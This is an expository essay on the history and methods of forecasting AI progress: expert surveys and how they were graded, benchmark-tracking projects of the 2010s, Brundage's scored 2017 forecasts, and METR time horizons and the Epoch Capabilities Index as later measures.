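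Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore found that making all their forecasts somewhat earlier or later raised the score to between 0.24 and 0.29, and that shuffling the forecasts among the tasks raised it to 0.31. He concluded that they had done fairly well.

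That conclusion is fair for the total number of tasks but much weaker for individual tasks. A forecaster who expected AI to achieve nine of the 32 tasks, and so gave each a probability of 28%, would have scored 0.22. Levermore rounded most probabilities down to 10, 50 or 90%, which he estimated worsened the researchers' score by 5 to 10%. The researchers therefore probably beat this crude rule, but not by much. AI had achieved six of the 24 tasks that he entered at 10% and three of the seven that he entered at 50%. The researchers had underestimated progress in writing and coding and overestimated it in games and robotics.

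The writer Scott Alexander graded the same tasks separately in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six that came before their median date and six that came later or were overdue, although his table seems to show at least seven in the second group. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling" and was especially impressed that the panel had predicted school essays for 2023. But that date came from only half the panel, and the other half was doubtful even about 2026.

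An equal count of early and late tasks in 2023 proves little, because a task with a median date of 2026 could be early or undecided by then, but not late. Alexander adds that the researchers' 90% ranges had failed only once, for Angry Birds. The 90% dates had passed for only three tasks, so one failure is not a good record.

### Disputes over what counts as done

Alexander counted the school essay as met, but Levermore did not. Most of the other grading difficulties come from the wording of the questions. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019 but did not reliably beat the best players, and neither grader counted that task as met. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human reference on all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark. The question covered "all Atari games", of which there are hundreds, so both graders marked the task unmet. A looser reading seems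 reasonable, because researchers had picked most of the 57 at random from a longer list.

In the Python question, the system was to receive only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Language models had been trained on many sorting programs, so a strict grader could refuse to count their success, though Levermore and Alexander both accepted it.

Angry Birds is listed among the failures, but no leading lab seems to have tried hard to win at it. Its place there may reflect labs' priorities more than their abilities, which makes it hard to judge whether the milestone was feasible. Levermore counted only public achievements and acknowledged that his total was therefore probably too low.

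### The repeat surveys

Baobao Zhang, one of the 2016 survey's organisers, ran a follow-up with other colleagues in 2019 that matched 49 people to their earlier answers. Following the same people rules out a changed sample as the cause of a changed median. But each person had answered questions about only four tasks in 2016, which left about six answers per task, divided between two forms of the question. Zhang's team also reworded many questions, so much of the 2019 data can't be compared directly with the original.

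In 2022 Katja Grace repeated the survey with nearly identical wording and about 740 mostly new respondents. Their median date for AI winning at poker was 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, and all the graders Alexander consulted accepted that as meeting the milestone. Three months after the survey, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the graders judged to have met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

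Alexander found that the forecast date for the median task had moved three years later in the six years between surveys. He suspects that many people choose a number of years that sounds sensible for a hard problem, whatever year it is. The early speech surveys fit this well, since their average forecasts put a transcriber 23, 27 and then 26 years away. If he is right, the 2016 respondents did well partly because "five to ten years" happened to be correct that time. This habit doesn't explain every forecast, though, because the 2022 respondents moved the date for publishable theorems 29 years earlier and the date for the Putnam competition 24 years earlier.

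Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the forecast dates for the original 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average. The survey also added a question about long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as those that carry a Millennium Prize, and the combined forecast was 27 years, or 2050. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, found by its AI agents. The 2016 forecasts for the two mathematics tasks, around 2050 and 2060, now look decades too late, although the theorem task also required a system to choose what to prove, and to do so routinely.

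The ten-year dates from the original survey arrived in mid-2026. Nobody seems to have published a full scoring since then, so it is still unsettled whether the nine ten-year tasks that Levermore marked unmet were achieved in time.

### Experts against trend lines

Speech transcription allows two comparisons between extrapolated trends and researchers' forecasts, with opposite results. In the first, error rates on an early task had halved every 19 months in the 1990s. Extending that pace from the best Switchboard result of 1996 put human-level transcription in about 2002, while researchers surveyed in 1997 predicted 2020, which was far closer to the actual date.

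In 2015 the trend line was closer. Microsoft had reached an error rate of 18.5% on Switchboard in August 2011, and IBM and Google had announced 8% for conversational speech in May 2015. If errors kept shrinking by a constant percentage, the time needed to reach the 5.9% of Microsoft's professional transcribers was

ln(8 / 5.9) / (ln(18.5 / 8) / 3.75) ≈ 1.4 years

which gives autumn 2016. A straight line gives early 2016. The researchers surveyed that year said 2030.

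This back-test makes the trend look more accurate than it should, because it uses two results that may not come from the same recordings and a human error rate that nobody had measured yet. With the older human figure of 4%, the curve predicts 2018, but the best published error rate was still 4.3% in early 2022. The researchers may also have been thinking of harder speech than Switchboard. Still, two results from the new methods moved the trend's predicted date by many years, while the survey median moved by five.

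The combined forecast from 2016 put the translation milestone in 2024, the year the best systems overtook the human translations in several WMT language pairs. In 2022, the company Translated used a straight-line projection from editing times to forecast that machine output would be as good as a professional's in late 2026. The two forecasts can't be ranked because Translated's used a stricter standard and was made six years later.

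Most of the dates in the 2016 survey can't be compared with forecasts from performance records. Nobody had kept yearly scores for folding laundry, writing essays or composing hit songs. Go had a long rating record, but AlphaGo had already won when the survey took place, and the survey asked about learning from few games, which nobody had tracked. Atari had scores, and Brundage forecast that the best median score across the games would be 300 to 500% at the end of 2017. But the survey asked about every game, so its date depended on the hardest one, and a median gives almost no information about the hardest game.

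More recent forecasts suggest that experts and trend lines can both underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, though they were closer than the public or superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting world events). The figures Todd published in 2025 for what a "continuation of trend" would bring by the end of 2026 were also too low.

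## Projects of the 2010s that collected AI performance data

Researchers in the 2016 survey had to guess dates for many tasks because nobody had kept yearly scores for them. The scores that did exist were scattered across papers, contest websites and blogs. During the 2010s, several groups collected these results so that people could compare progress across fields without reading each field's literature.

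### AI Impacts and the AI Index

In 2014, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts, a website organised around questions about the future of AI. Its researchers collected chess ratings, Go ranks and image recognition scores to find out how often progress jumps ahead of its trend and how long machines take to pass through the range of human ability. They therefore often compared machines with several levels of human ability instead of one.

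Choosing the question before choosing the data suits forecasting. But each page is a separate historical study that goes out of date unless someone redoes it. The site mostly reported other people's forecasts, including those from Grace's surveys of researchers.

The AI Index, a yearly report led by a committee from universities and companies, covered more subjects in less detail. Its first edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), recorded activity, such as conference attendance and investment in start-ups, and technical performance, such as how well computers understood images or proved theorems. It also listed areas where machines had approached or passed human performance, discussed why such comparisons are difficult, and included comments from experts. The editors offered the report as a starting point for measuring progress, not as a forecast.

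The AI Index also combined trends from universities and industry into an experimental "AI Vibrancy Index". This may show how active the field is, but it is a poor basis for forecasting what AI will be able to do, because attendance and investment can rise while test scores do not improve.

The AI Index reached its seventh edition in 2024. The 2019 edition tracked three times as many datasets as the one before. According to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), the Index illustrates performance with selected benchmarks for each type of task, so the editors' choice of benchmarks affects how fast the field seems to be moving.

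### The EFF notebook

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, launched its AI Progress Measurement project in 2017. EFF said that there was no good single place to find the state of the art, and that it wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon raise legal, political and safety questions. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), the resulting online notebook, contains tables and charts.

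Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser sorted their data into problems, metrics and measurements. A problem is an ability, such as image classification. A metric is a test of that ability, and a measurement is one program's score on the test on one date. A version of the data with scores up to September 2017 had 58 problems, 134 metrics and 1,702 measurements.

Many of the notebook's measurements came from earlier collections, including Grace's 2013 study, the Swedish chess list and a set of progress measurements by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage. A match between the notebook and one of these collections is therefore not independent confirmation.

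The team listed problems even when no test for them existed. Of the 58 problems, 34 had no metric, such as learning an important fact from a single example and preventing an AI agent from copying itself without limit. This is a strength, because a collection that starts from published scores leaves such abilities out.

The charts could show only what people had measured, and 58 of the 134 metrics were for Atari video games, with Pitfall entered twice under different spellings. Eckersley and Nasser marked 62 metrics (46%) as solved, including 46 of the Atari metrics. Without Atari, the share is 16 out of 76 (21%).

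They called human performance "a very arbitrary standard", though a familiar one, and labelled some problems by whether capable people, only the best people and organisations, or nobody could solve them. The choice of human standard could affect whether a metric counted as solved, as text prediction shows. The better a program predicts English text, the fewer bits per character it needs to store it. In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated that human predictions would bring this down to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The best program in the notebook needed 1.27 bits, and the notebook lists the metric as solved. That result is just within the top of Shannon's range, and a program would have needed about half as many bits to reach the bottom.

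The notebook contained no forecasts. Eckersley and Nasser said that they did not know when human-level AI would arrive and that the project was not meant to find out. They also said that "a tiny number" of people were doing a large task. EFF later archived the notebook with a notice that the project had been active during 2017 and that nobody had updated it since.

### From a paper to a chart

*Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension*, one of the papers in the notebook, describes a program that answers questions about a passage. In one test, the program reads part of a children's book and supplies a missing word. The notebook lists separate scores for missing names and missing common nouns, so this paper produced several data points.

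The paper had more than one version, so the editors also had to choose dates. Under their rules, a result that stayed the same in later versions took the date of the first version. If a later version improved the result, contributors could keep only the original score, or add the new one too if it was interesting or close to the state of the art. The notebook has both scores for this paper.

| Date in the notebook | Program | Missing names | Missing nouns |
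|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AS Reader | 71.0% | 68.9% |
| June 2016 | Gated-Attention Reader | 71.9% | 69.4% |
| August 2016 | AoA Reader | 72.0% | 69.4% |
| December 2016 | NSE | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| December 2016 | Gated-Attention Reader, revised | 74.9% | 70.7% |

In the chart of these scores by date, the best score for missing names rises from 71.0% to 74.9% in nine months, or about 5 points a year. If the editors had given the revised result the date of the paper's first version, the same rise would have appeared to take three months, or about 15 points a year. Eckersley and Nasser admitted that they had not carefully checked the versions for roughly their first 100 measurements.

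The editors took the scores for NSE, a rival program, from the Gated-Attention paper and dated them to December, but their translation table dates the NSE paper to July. December may therefore be when someone quoted the scores rather than when NSE first achieved them.

Other charts combine results that are not comparable. The chess chart gives Rybka 1.1 a rating of 2,995 in May 2006 and Rybka 1.2 a rating of 2,902 that December. The newer version looks 93 points weaker because the two ratings come from different lists. On the Atari game Alien, one learning algorithm has scores of 3,069, 1,620 and 634, which come from different papers and different ways of starting the game. The image series gives 7.4% for ImageNet in 2014, although that year's winner had an error rate of 6.7%.

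A less important discrepancy is in Microsoft's August 2011 error rate on the Switchboard telephone calls, which the notebook lists as 16.1% and Moore's timeline lists as 18.5%. A constant-percentage trend fitted in 2015 reaches the level of professional transcribers about three months later with the lower figure than with the higher one.

### Papers With Code

Papers With Code, launched in 2018, used software and volunteers to make up for the shortage of staff. *AI Study Guide* (Tian, 2019) describes how the site added tables of the best results for each task. The site covered more than 60,000 papers, reused data from several open projects, and let anyone edit the entries. The team had also labelled the tasks in more than 1,600 recent abstracts by hand.

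*Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a talk by Robert Stojnic of Papers With Code and gives later totals for the site of more than 120,000 papers and 2,500 leaderboards. That is almost 19 times as many leaderboards as the EFF notebook had metrics. The site mainly ranked programs against each other, so forecasters often had to look elsewhere for a measure of human performance.

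Researchers used the site's data to study how benchmark scores usually develop, though the site itself made no forecasts. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* used the data, after extensive manual sorting, to trace scores on vision and language benchmarks. Scores improved continuously on some benchmarks, as they had on ImageNet, and levelled off on others. On still others, they stayed flat and then improved in a burst, which a forecaster extending the flat part of the curve would miss.

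Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut the site down in July 2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that some of the lost information, including historical benchmark tables, cannot be fully recovered. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* directs readers to an archive for past results and to CodeSOTA itself for current ones. CodeSOTA therefore has an interest in describing the gap as large, but both sources agree that the record is no longer maintained.

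The AI company Hugging Face said it would continue the work of Papers With Code, which accepted results from any platform. Hugging Face includes a result only if the model is publicly available on its own site and works with its evaluation software. Its tables therefore omit a company's best model if that model is private, and may understate the state of the art.

### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

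Miles Brundage used performance records to make forecasts that he could check within a year. He chose Atari because a program that learns dozens of different games shows some generality. Researchers put the games on a common scale:

score = 100 × (program − random play) / (human tester − random play)

A program that plays at random scores 0%, and one that matches DeepMind's professional game tester scores 100%. The mean across games can be misleading. If a program scores 100% on 56 games and 50,000% on one, its median is 100% but its mean is 975%.

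In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best mean and median scores and extended each series with a straight line and an exponential curve. In May he predicted a median of roughly 190 to 250% by the end of the year, assuming that the result would fall between the line and the curve. In January 2017 he judged the prediction about right. He later put the best 2016 median at about 150%, or 250% for programs tuned separately for each game, so the prediction seems to have been right only if the tuned programs are counted.

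Brundage then published a list of forecasts for 2017 with a probability for each. He scored them in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) with help from two specialists.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300 and 500% | 80% | True (434%) |
| Best median Atari score between 400 and 500% | 60% | True (434%) |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500 and 4,000% | 60% | True |
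| No broadly human-level AI | 95% | True |
| Over 120% on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False |
| Mean and median over 120% on Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | True (165% and 133.5%) |
| A "really impressive" result in transferring skills between tasks | 70% | False |
| Better than human results on most speech benchmarks | 60% | False |
| No person beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True |
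| One of the top three programs in a StarCraft contest uses deep learning | 60% | False (the fourth did) |
| An Atari program matches A3C, a 2016 program, with 5% of the data | 70% | True |

He reported a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. His sum contains twelve terms, although only eleven forecasts had outcomes. The extra term is a forecast he had said he would leave out, about which methods would produce the result in skill transfer. Without it, the score is 0.21.

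Brundage called this score barely better than chance and became less confident in short-term forecasts, his own and other people's. However, the score is weak evidence of poor calibration. His average confidence was 70%, and 64% of the forecasts came true. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same probabilities would expect a Brier score of 0.19. Much of his score therefore comes from cautious probabilities such as 60%, and eleven forecasts are too few to show whether he was overconfident.

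All four of his wrong forecasts overestimated progress, although some had no upper limit and so could not have been wrong by underestimating it. For speech and Montezuma's Revenge, he thought he had relied too much on a few optimistic experts. He had also treated excitement about skill transfer as a sign that success was near, but researchers may work on a problem because it is hard.

The forecasts based on numerical trends did best, and he remained impressed by simple extrapolation. But all of them concerned Atari, the area he knew best, so it is unclear how much of their success came from the trends and how much from his knowledge. The forecasts also overlap, since one program, Ape-X, settled both forecasts about the median.

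Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier programs. Rainbow had the best median score among programs with resources comparable to those of 2016, at 223%. Marc Bellemare, who helped with the scoring, thought the three forecasts of Atari scores would have failed if judged at equal computing power. In that case Brundage's Brier score would have been 0.30, worse than if he had given every forecast a 50% probability.

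The forecast about learning from less data was also hard to judge, because it depended on how many frames of play A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed about 320 million. By that figure, Rainbow had needed 7 or 8% as many frames to match A3C, and the forecast was false. But he could not find the figure in the A3C paper, and after comparing other papers he estimated about a billion frames, which put Rainbow well under 5% and made the forecast true.

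### Gaps in the records

More than 150 specialists, including several people who ran these collections, attended Stanford's October 2019 workshop on measuring AI. Mishra and colleagues group the unsolved problems in measuring AI under six headings, ranging from defining AI to measuring the risks of systems in use. The most important for performance records is identifying what contributes to technical progress, and computing power is a large contributor.

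The collections rarely recorded computing power. Eckersley and Nasser wanted to track training speed and efficiency but did not. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Raymond Perrault of the AI Index said that authors were increasingly reporting the computation they used. His colleague Jack Clark compared the lack of standard measures to a car industry in which one company advertised "foxpower" and another "flypower". Without this information, a forecaster cannot tell whether a rising score reflects better methods or more computing power.

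A collection of published results also leaves out failed attempts and anything companies keep private. Published comparisons can be misleading too, because researchers may tune their own program more carefully than the older one they compare it with. Shane Storks and colleagues warned at the workshop that a simpler model with better tuning may later match a complex one. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found many examples in research on networks of linked items. In 57.3% of the papers that used a dataset called Cornell, none of the advanced methods reported beat the best known result from a simple type of neural network.

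Tasks usually entered the collections after becoming popular, which adds to the selection effects Grace described in 2013. By September 2017 the notebook's series for SQuAD, a well-known reading test, covered less than eleven months. The number of people working on a task can also affect its trend. Bernard Ghanem, who ran a yearly contest in recognising activities in video, told the workshop that gains were slowing and that the cost of data and computing limited who could take part. If costs had been lower, more people might have taken part and his chart might have shown a different trend.

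Mishra and colleagues note that researchers abandon easier datasets for harder ones, as happened in speech recognition. A chart can also stop rising because people stop updating it. In the notebook's September 2017 table for the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the best score is 96.5%, from February 2015, and no later entry beats it. Lapsed record-keeping probably explains this apparent plateau, since the number of entries falls from 23 for 2015 to 5 for 2016, and the table for handwritten digits ends in January 2016. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that many leaderboards are still not updated regularly and may omit new models.

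Matching a human score was also weak evidence that a program had human-level ability. Christopher Potts told the workshop that comparisons between programs and people often underestimate people, and that programs with high scores can fail after small changes to the test. For example, a person asked what "Father Chrostmas" is also known as will notice the misspelling and answer "Santa Claus", but a language program of the time might well have failed.

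Stojnic asked whether software could read papers and maintain the tables automatically. Eckersley and Nasser had already listed automatically finding new results as one of the notebook's open problems. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* now does much of this for one field, but its developers report that it can still mix results from different test procedures. They add that even people find it hard to decide which results are compatible.

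## Which practices later forecasters kept, and which they changed

The collections of the 2010s listed each benchmark separately, so forecasters had no common unit for comparing progress at Atari with progress at reading. Two newer measures provide one. The evaluation group METR measures a model's ability in human working time, and the research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one index. Both measures resemble older methods, although their developers mostly credit other sources.

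### Task length as a score

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR gave 170 tasks, mostly in software, to AI models and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The tasks took people between one second and 30 hours. Recognising a type of file, for example, takes three seconds, and speeding up a program for testing trades takes eight hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time of the tasks that it completes half the time. If h is the horizon and t is the human time for a task, METR's formula amounts to

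odds of success = (h / t)^β

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's model o3, from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were typically about a fifth as long, which implies a β of roughly 0.86. A model like o3 would then have an 80% chance on a 22-minute task and a 22% chance on an eight-hour one.

The Elo formula has the same shape, with an opponent in place of the task, but the likeness seems to be only mathematical. METR's reference list includes nothing on chess ratings and nothing by Grace, Moravec or Hanson. METR credits item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together, and Richard Ngo's 2023 proposal to compare AI with experts given a fixed amount of time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls the time-horizon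 idea "novel and interesting".

METR made its forecast by ordinary trend extrapolation. Horizons had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, when GPT-2's horizon was two seconds. METR extended this trend to a horizon of 167 hours (one month of work) and got a central estimate of mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued.

A time horizon is easier to understand than a rating, but equal proportional increases in it are not equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the exponential growth in horizons.

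### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks in much the way that Elo ratings compare players who have never met, through opponents they share. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose α is 1 throughout. On an easy benchmark, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73%, which puts B one unit above A. On a harder benchmark, B scores 50% and model C scores 73%, so C is one unit above B and two above A. A and C were never tested on the same benchmark, but the formula predicts that C would score 88% on the easy one.

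The team fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. As with Elo ratings, adding a constant to every number doesn't change the predictions, so they set one benchmark's difficulty to zero. They mention Elo only in passing, noting that chess puzzles can have ratings too, and compare their method to item response theory. Their method resembles the chess lists more than METR's measure does, but like METR's, it didn't come to AI forecasting from those lists.

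The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. To interpret this rate, Ho and colleagues converted capabilities into METR's time horizons. Their conversion gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports 2 hours 17 minutes. A gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months.

They also back-tested their method by fitting a line to the data available in September 2024. It slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With the later data included, the yearly gain rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units in April 2024. However, the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none, which weakens the evidence for a speed-up.

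Progress seems to have sped up again in 2026, at least at one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on the Epoch index since October 2025 as before. METR estimates the overall speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can check the benchmark scores, as they could check a chess list, but not the rest of the evidence.

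### Separating computing power from algorithms

With a long series of capabilities, Ho and colleagues could also estimate how much of the progress came from better algorithms. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the computing power used in training and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data, so that only computing power differed. This is the logic of the matches between copies of Belle, applied to training. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

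e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. Algorithms would account for 0.297 of the 0.55 units gained annually, or 54%, close to the third to a half that Grace had estimated for very different programs.

The agreement means little, because the plausible range for the yearly reduction runs from none to 50-fold. Three of Meta's model families give reductions of 4-, 5- and 20-fold. The formula also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach's experiments with the transformer contradict.

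Ho and colleagues define algorithmic progress as Hernandez and Brown did in 2020, but they cite studies from 2023 and 2024 for the definition, so any influence from the older work seems indirect. METR directly cites one early source, the 2018 estimate by Amodei and Hernandez of how fast training computation was growing.

### Human times and who supplied them

Human comparisons have improved more clearly. The human reference for ImageNet came mainly from one person, while METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, people worked in the same environment as the AI, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for success and speed. They averaged about five years of relevant experience.

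METR also tested how much the time a task took depended on who did it. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems in METR's own software as its regular maintainers did. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project.

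Even so, the human times are less reliable than the number of attempts suggests. METR averages only successful attempts, and 29% of the tasks in the enlarged set that Nguyen and Fithian analysed have a value supplied by an expert instead of measured times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, but that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The growth rate of the horizons is much more reliable than their lengths, unless METR's stronger contractors tended to get the harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out.

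METR cites none of the early speech or image comparisons, but it does cite the 2024 edition of the AI Index for its dates of human-level performance, so one project of the 2010s contributed directly to the later work. The practice of timing people may not last, because it is expensive for long tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes to predict human times for new benchmarks from AI models' results, without timing anyone.

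### Written forecasts and their scores

Publishing dated forecasts and grading them, as Brundage did for 2017, has become more common. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, AI 2027, which describes a very rapid rise to superhuman AI. They measured the pace of events relative to the scenario, so a change that took eight months instead of a predicted six would count as 75%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace on numerical measures at about 65%, and in July revised it to about 75%. The result depends on how the predictions are averaged, since the median of the individual predictions in February was 84%.

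Todd scored a wider group of forecasters in October 2026 and found that they mostly made the opposite error. His own formal forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. The table lists some of the forecasts he reviewed.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
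| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| An 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026 | Todd | On track in October |
| $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July |
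| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them in September 2026 |

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had given AI only a 7% chance of such a mathematical result by December 2027. Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, although it also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred.

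He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between it and the older trend. He also misjudged low scores, treating a rise from 2 to 4% as similar to one from 10 to 12%, when on a logarithmic curve it is as large a step as one from 10 to 20%. Epoch's formula supports this. With a slope of 1, it gives 0.71 units for the rise from 2 to 4%, 0.81 for 10 to 20%, and only 0.20 for 10 to 12%. Forecasters who fitted straight lines to speech and image scores faced the same choice of scale.

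The direction of these errors matches only part of the earlier record. Speech researchers in 2009 and Karpathy in 2011 also underestimated progress, because they expected existing methods to continue. But Simon, Dostert and the car companies predicted advances far too early, and all four of Brundage's wrong forecasts overestimated progress. The developers' optimism is the more consistent pattern, though it was much milder in 2025 than in the car companies' forecasts. Todd's misses are also not independent, since a single acceleration could have made most of those forecasts too low.

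The one direct continuation is the 2024 researcher survey that Todd cites, which is part of AI Impacts' series. Its date for the mathematics milestone was 2054, four years later than the date given in 2023. Forecasters' scoring of their own predictions seems to have developed separately. Lifland and Kokotajlo present theirs as a complement to their own models of AI timelines, and Todd made his formal forecasts through a panel.

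### General models and short-lived tests

Early forecasters tracked successive programs on one task. Rybka only played chess and AlexNet only labelled photographs, so their results could not have been placed on one scale. Epoch's method works only because general models are tested on many of the same benchmarks. A single number describes each model's performance fairly well, but not completely. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that required understanding images.

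Benchmarks also saturate much faster now. ImageNet's classification contest lasted from 2010 to 2017, whereas Ho and colleagues report that most benchmarks now saturate within years or even months. METR's own tasks soon had this problem. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already considered her forecast much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contained her whole range. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they could not be used to score her 24-hour median reliably.

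Having few long tasks also makes a score easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the models it discusses. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning exercises, which AI companies were already training their models to do. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The essay doesn't claim that the companies targeted the chart, but it argues that gains on such tasks probably don't carry over to other work.

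METR responded in November 2026 with longer, more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

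### Benchmark trends and practical work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real jobs. He compares time horizons estimated from the Epoch index with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he derives a horizon of 26.7 hours from the index. This is 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

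Part of this gap probably comes from whose working time was used for comparison. METR found that insiders work 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, which could explain much of the 33-fold difference if the companies measured tasks by the time their own employees need. Naam's horizons are also converted from an index, and they are well beyond the length METR thought its original tasks could measure. But he is right that automatically scored tasks leave out much of ordinary work, as METR acknowledges.

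Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. This claim about speed is harder to explain away, because a constant difference between insiders and contractors would lower the level of the curve without changing its slope, and METR's original study found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If the slower growth continues, forecasts based on the trend will give dates that are too early for practical work, even if models reach the benchmark scores on time. But four months of data from one company is too little to establish a slope.
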